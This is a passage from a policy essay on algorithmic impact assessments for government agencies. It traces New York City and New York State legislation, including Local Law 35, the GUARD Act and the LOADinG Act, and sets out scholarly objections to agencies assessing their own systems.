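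Richardson and the other contributors also suggested a numerical test for disproportionate impact. It resembles the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If a program accepts 50 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants, the second rate is 70 percent of the first, so the program fails. Under the shadow report's version, an agency could keep a system that failed only if it explained publicly why the system was necessary and why no less discriminatory alternative would do. However, the test as written applies when rates vary "by four-fifths or more," which taken literally would catch only much larger gaps, so a city would have to reword it before using it.

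The shadow report mostly criticized the task force's process. The task force spent its first fall and winter mainly on defining "automated decision system." It did not follow up on the coalition's August 2018 letter, which named more than 127 experts and organizations it could consult. At the first public forum, the chairs ended public comments half an hour early. The task force never advertised that summer's community meetings on its website. The contributors advised other governments to give such task forces the power to demand information, a budget for independent experts, and money to pay members from outside government.

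City Hall released the official report first and did not directly answer these points in it, but it did include a defense. The three co-chairs wrote that they had no models to follow and "couldn't be more proud" of the members. They counted six community sessions across the five boroughs, in addition to the two forums. Members who favored general recommendations argued that too much detail would suggest more certainty than they had. Consensus was also an advantage, according to the report, because recommendations that agencies had already accepted were the most likely to take effect.

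### From an algorithms officer to the GUARD Act

On the day he released the report, de Blasio signed an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations. The position was a modest version of the central office. A week later, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reports on the systems agencies use. The bill became Local Law 35 of 2022 and revived part of the list that the Council had dropped in 2017.

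The city's Office of Technology and Innovation now compiles the reports required by Local Law 35. They cover algorithmic tools with a "material public impact," according to an official's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). This leaves out some uses of AI and includes some tools that are not AI. The list for 2025 appeared in March 2026, so New Yorkers may learn about a tool more than a year after an agency starts using it. Local Law 35 includes only one of the AI Now framework's five elements, public notice, and that notice comes too late to affect a purchase.

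According to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 19 agencies reported 86 algorithmic tools for 2025, and another 39 reported none. The three previous reports listed 31, 46 and 55 tools. Part of the growth may come from better reporting, since the office had asked 24 more offices to take part in 2024. Government Technology reported that the Council has called compliance with the law inconsistent.

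Listing the tools agencies use does not regulate how they use them. The city issued an AI Action Plan in 2023, but agencies did not have to follow it. In November 2025 the Council passed a package called the GUARD Act, which City & State (2025) described as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. intro.nyc's *Local Laws of 2025* lists the package's three parts. Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, Local Law 193 sets basic standards for agencies' use of AI, and Local Law 195 requires a public list of the AI systems the new office has assessed.

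Local Law 188 comes closest to the AI Now framework. According to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office assesses a tool's risks before an agency deploys it, runs a public platform for comments and questions about specific tools, takes complaints and carries out corrective action. The city therefore has some form of notice, comment and challenge. It also has an assessment, though a central office is responsible for it. The summary includes no access for outside researchers, no comment period before deployment and no right to sue.

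The central office and the online platform closely match the task force's recommendations. The provision for corrective action goes further, into enforcement, on which the task force's members could not agree. The New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025) credits neither the task force nor AI Now, and similar provisions alone do not show that the Council borrowed from either.

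The technology office had opposed the bill. At a hearing in October 2024, the sponsor, Jennifer Gutiérrez, summarized its concern that a new office might unintentionally undo work under the action plan and Local Law 35, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of Intro 199* (2024). The bill passed 48–0. But in July 2026 the city was overdue in creating the office, City & State (2026) reported, and the decision had fallen to a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

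### New York State's LOADinG Act

New York State has twice enacted impact assessment requirements and repealed them before they took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in December 2024. According to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, it would have required state agencies to assess certain automated systems, send the assessments to the governor and legislature, and keep meaningful human review. The act also barred agencies from using the systems to displace their employees.

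Most of these rules were due to start a year later. In February 2025 Hochul signed an amendment that repealed the assessments and the human review. That December she signed an expansion that restored the assessments and extended them to every government agency in the state, including local ones such as New York City's. Agencies would also have had to publish the assessments online, with sensitive material removed, according to BillTrack50. In February 2026 a second amendment repealed these requirements.

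*New York's LOADinG Act*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, traces all four enactments. The institute opposes the act's job protections and argues that an accountability law became a public employment law. Its view of the protections is open to dispute, but the dates and repeals are a matter of public record. The job protections, which unions had lobbied to extend, survived both amendments and now cover nearly every public employer in the state. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated the amendments in private, and the sponsor explained the first by saying that some of the original requirements were unnecessarily burdensome.

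Even at its broadest, the act included only self-assessment and public notice from the five elements. In the New York State Senate's text of the December 2025 version, the article on automated decisions had four sections, covering definitions, disclosure, impact assessments and submission to the governor and legislature. None was devoted to public comment, outside researchers or a right to challenge.

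Only limited public notice remains. The state keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and state agencies must disclose automated tools they use in employment decisions. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, requires cities, counties, school districts and public universities to disclose such tools only "to the extent feasible." The amended framework expires in July 2028. None of these sources traces the act's assessments to AI Now.

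## Objections to assessment by the agency itself

Canada's Directive and New York State's repealed law both put the agency that wants a system in charge of assessing it. AI Now's framework did too, with its other four elements meant to check the agency's work. By 2021 several researchers were asking whether an assessment run by the agency itself can protect anyone. They wanted impact assessments to succeed. Most of them had worked together at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, so their objections overlap.

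### Measuring a stand-in for harm

An assessor can't observe harm that hasn't happened yet, so they measure something that is supposed to track it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls this an "impact" and argues that it can differ greatly from the harm. Environmental assessors, for example, estimate how much pollution a project will add to a river, but not the illness that follows. *Assembling Accountability* (Data & Society, 2021) gives the example of hiring software, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfairly losing a job.

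Metcalf and colleagues' main government example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of suspected child abuse to help screeners decide which ones to investigate. The software predicts two proxies for abuse: whether a child will be reported again if the screener drops the case, and whether the county will place the child in foster care if the case goes ahead. Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* examined the system, objected that it uses records of how public agencies have treated families to predict how the same agencies will treat them next.

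Such a system could pass an assessment. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 reported families, and 50 families in each have a child in danger. Caseworkers in the first neighborhood have removed those 50 children. Caseworkers in the second are quicker to distrust parents and have removed 100, half of them from safe homes. A model that predicts removals perfectly would flag 50 families in the first neighborhood and 100 in the second. Measured against removals, its error rate is zero in both, so it would pass any test that compares error rates, even though 50 safe families in the second neighborhood would be investigated. To catch this, the assessor would have to check whether the removals were justified.

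An assessor can count facial recognition's errors, which have led police to arrest the wrong people. But Data & Society points out that the technology can discourage people from assembling freely even when it works as designed. Better accuracy doesn't help someone who stays away from a protest for fear of being identified, and may give them more reason to be afraid.

The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of numbers. In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants followed the standard list of rights. Under the right to security, they warned that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed." Facebook removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military partly in response to the report, but according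 to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis at all.

This objection partly applies to the 2018 text. Reisman and colleagues told agencies to examine not only the software but also the history of discrimination where they would use it and how judges or police officers interpret its results. An assessor who followed that advice in the invented case would have examined the caseworkers. However, they also wanted each agency to choose its list of harms in advance, and Metcalf and colleagues doubt that any single body, even a regulator, knows enough to write a complete list. The objection applies more strongly to Canada's questionnaire, which has fixed questions and points.

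An agency can choose questions that make its system look good unless it has to use a fixed list, which will leave out whatever its writers didn't think of. A reasonable compromise is a short compulsory list plus open questions that outsiders can add to. The AI Now framework leaves room for these additions during the comment period, in the researchers' work after launch, and at renewal.

Nobody can prove that an assessment's list of harms is complete. Checking whether it caught them all requires another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when people with different kinds of knowledge, including those the system affects, agree that the assessment has covered enough, and some body has the authority to act on their judgment.

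### Who judges the assessment

Data & Society borrows its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, who described a relationship in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an agency isn't held to account just by being open and publishing a frank assessment of its own system.

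*Assembling Accountability* compares impact assessments in five fields, including privacy, human rights and city budgets, and finds ten components common to all of them. AI Now's 2018 framework covers some of these components in detail but leaves others out.

| Component | What AI Now proposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy (the law or norm behind the process) | Requirements on agencies, with New York City's purchasing process as an example | The text of a law |
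| Actor and forum | The agency answers to the public, then to an oversight body or a court | Which body, and what standard it applies |
| Catalyzing event (what triggers an assessment) | A plan to acquire a system by any route | Who corrects an agency's definition before a dispute |
| Time frame | Before the final decision, with regular renewal | What happens if a system changes between renewals |
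| Public access | Published documents and a plain summary | How much a vendor may still withhold |
| Public consultation | Early talks with communities and a comment period | Whether the agency must answer comments |
| Method | Issues chosen in advance, and research methods suited to each system | Minimum tests |
| Assessors | Agency staff, then outside researchers | Who pays the researchers |
| Impacts | Inaccuracy, bias, and allocative and representational harms | How to weigh harms against benefits |
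| Harms and redress | A plan to fix problems, and a challenge that can stop the system | Compensation for people already harmed |

Some of these gaps are harmless. Data & Society found that laws creating impact assessments rarely dictate methods, which experts, regulators and courts work out over time. Minimum tests could develop in the same way. The lack of a forum is more serious because the other parts depend on it. For instance, if no outside body can reject an agency's definition of "automated decision system," the agency can avoid the whole procedure by defining the term to exclude its own systems.

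Data & Society sees the forum in AI Now's proposal as the democratic process and the courts, where residents comment, vote and sue. It concludes that such proposals mainly address secrecy in government and don't necessarily detect harms such as racial bias in policing. That understates what the 2018 text offers, since it would give researchers access to running systems so that they can find such patterns. But the researchers could do no more than publish what they find. Elections are also poorly suited to correcting a piece of software, especially one used mostly on people with little political influence.

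Public comment doesn't solve the problem of self-assessment either. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cautions that public participation in an assessment is not the same as accountability to the public. An agency can hold a well-attended hearing and then do what it had already planned. Data & Society adds that taking part takes time, and that those most at risk often find it hardest to attend or may not know that a system affects them.

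When an organization acts as its own forum, it also decides what the rules mean. Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh, whose work Metcalf and colleagues and Data & Society both use, call this "legal endogeneity." When a law is vague, organizations define compliance themselves, and their definition gradually becomes the accepted one. Canada's defense department, for example, decided that a hiring tool needed no assessment because the tool did not make the final decision.

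The second objection is right that the 2018 text has a gap, though a smaller one than Canada's Directive, which gives the public no way to challenge an assessment. Reisman and colleagues named a court or oversight body as the last resort, but they presented a new government-wide oversight body only as one option for funding and support. The obvious reply is to create that body and give it the power to reject an assessment. AI Now's shadow report moved in this direction by adding a permanent independent enforcer. It kept self-assessment as the starting point but gave up much of the earlier flexibility about who would supervise it.

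### Paperwork

Even a strong forum may receive uninformative documents. Selbst had earlier proposed impact assessments for police departments, and in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) he asked how private companies would carry them out. In his account, an assessment has two goals. It should make the people building a system think about its effects early, while changes are easy to make, and it should record what they decided and why, so that courts, regulators and later lawmakers can use the information.

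Selbst expects the first goal to fail in most companies. The regulator depends on the developers' cooperation because only they know enough to assess the system, but they work for a business that wants to make money and avoid lawsuits. An assessment may lead a company that cares about its social obligations to improve its design, but a company that cares only about compliance will just produce a document that satisfies the rule.

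Selbst is more hopeful about the second goal, because even incomplete records can be useful. He gives the example of a biased hiring model. In practice, liability under American discrimination law depends on whether the employer was at fault. To decide that, a judge would want to know why the employer trained the model to predict, say, sales rather than job tenure, what other data it could have used, and whether it tested a fairer version. At the time, employers had no regulatory incentive to write any of this down, and an assessment would make them do it.

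His medical example shows how an improvement can leave some people worse off. Suppose doctors negligently miss a condition in 20 percent of cases, and those patients can sue. An AI system then reduces the misses to 15 percent. A court is unlikely to find a hospital negligent for using a tool that saves lives, so patients injured in the remaining 15 percent of cases have no remedy. If the developer had to document where the tool performs badly, such as in patients with a second illness, doctors would know when to distrust it, and an injured patient might be able to show that the doctors should have done so.

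Selbst limits this argument to the private sector and says that public agencies need a separate discussion. Part of his explanation does not apply to agencies because they don't pursue profit, but they do have backlogs, budgets and lawyers, and they often buy software from companies that keep its workings secret. He also cites Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's comparison of the privacy assessments that two federal agencies wrote for similar radio-chip technology. The assessments differed vastly in quality although the same law applied to both, which suggests that an agency's culture matters a great deal, as a company's does.

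Selbst places AI Now's proposal with the environmental model, in which the agency answers open-ended questions at length, and treats the Canadian questionnaire as a separate, quicker type. An agency can't bluff through open-ended questions as easily as multiple-choice ones, but long answers can make the important facts hard to find, a common complaint about environmental impact statements.

Reisman and colleagues propose a right to challenge as the defense against box-ticking, but it only works where somebody has the time and money to use it. Selbst's reply is more robust because it requires less of the agency. Canada's employment insurance form was a weak self-assessment, but any critic could find its contradictions. The reply still depends on the agency publishing its assessment, because people can learn from a poor one only if they can read it.

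Selbst also acknowledges a political risk. Reformers "may get only one bite at the apple," he writes, and a legislature that has passed an assessment law may feel it has dealt with the problem. He thinks some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately. For most others, he would rather collect information first, because without it lawmakers only partly understand what they are regulating.

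### The limits of environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act lets an agency go ahead with a harmful project once it has studied the effects, and the Supreme Court's 2025 deference ruling in *Seven County* made those studies harder to challenge. A procedure copied from this law would let an agency document that its software discriminates and still use it, unless another law prohibited that.

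Metcalf and colleagues describe the act more generously, as empowering agencies to demand changes from private developers. A case in *Assembling Accountability* helps explain the difference. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. The company hired consultants to write the assessment, and the Bureau of Land Management reviewed it before deciding on a permit. The environmental act gave the bureau information, but its leverage to demand changes came from the company's need for the permit.

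A police department that buys software for itself needs no such permit. Like any agency assessing its own project, it is both the applicant, as Anadarko was, and the reviewer, as the bureau was. The environmental comparison is weakest here, because the most impressive environmental cases involve an outside applicant who needs the agency's approval.

Watkins and colleagues cite research by Serge Taylor showing that environmental impact assessment, which was meant to balance competing interests, has helped development projects go ahead. Data & Society notes that American courts have not reliably protected Black, brown and Indigenous communities under the National Environmental Policy Act. Assessors have sometimes failed to examine effects on the people living closest to a dangerous facility, or to seriously consider other sites, which left the site near a minority neighborhood as the only "viable"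 one. An agency could do the same with software by comparing its chosen system only with options that nobody would pick.

Still, a duty to study can have force when courts enforce it. Lawsuits have gradually defined what an adequate environmental assessment contains, and opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline won a ruling that its assessment fell short. Delay is expensive, so the threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to do the work properly. Greater judicial deference to agencies weakens that threat, and would do the same under any algorithmic assessment law that relied on judges to review the paperwork.

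This objection applies only partly to the 2018 framework, because AI Now wanted the public to be able to stop a system. But a judge can check whether an agency skipped a step far more easily than whether a system does a neighborhood more good than harm. Without a clear standard, a court might well defer to the agency on the second question, which is the important one.

In a footnote, Reisman and colleagues cited an arrangement that avoids some of this difficulty. Since 2016, Santa Clara County in California has required its elected Board of Supervisors to approve new surveillance technology before the county uses it. The supervisors don't need a legal standard to say no, and voters can remove them. They may also approve whatever the sheriff asks for. But the board is outside the agency and has a real veto, which the New Orleans council lacked. The framework would have been stronger if it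 had centered on such a veto rather than on a right to sue that no legislature had yet created.

### What practice can tell so far

In 2021 Watkins and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how, or even whether, algorithmic impact assessments would work. The evidence on audits by outsiders is better. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they made the most errors on women with dark skin. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini compared those systems with others that Gender Shades had not tested. Metcalf and colleagues report that the publicly audited systems were significantly less biased.

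This supports AI Now's proposal for researcher access more than its proposal for self-assessment. The auditors worked without the companies' permission and had no power over them except publicity. The comparison is limited because the second group of products had no earlier test against which to measure change. It also measured error rates, which are the kind of stand-in that Metcalf and colleagues warn about. Publicity alone may also influence a welfare office less than a company selling face recognition, because the office has less competition and less of a reputation to protect, and its clients can't go elsewhere.

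Outside auditors also have to know that a system exists, and in New York even the city's own task force never got a list. A Seattle law required city agencies to disclose their surveillance technology and write reports on it. By March 2018, according to Reisman and colleagues, the city had begun to publish a list of the technologies, but agencies had not started the reports on those already in use. Helsinki and Amsterdam later published registers of their algorithms. A list takes much less staff time than an assessment, and Data & Society warns that a legal duty to assess can remain only an ideal if agencies get no money or staff for it. Canada's departments were slow to publish assessments even under a binding rule.
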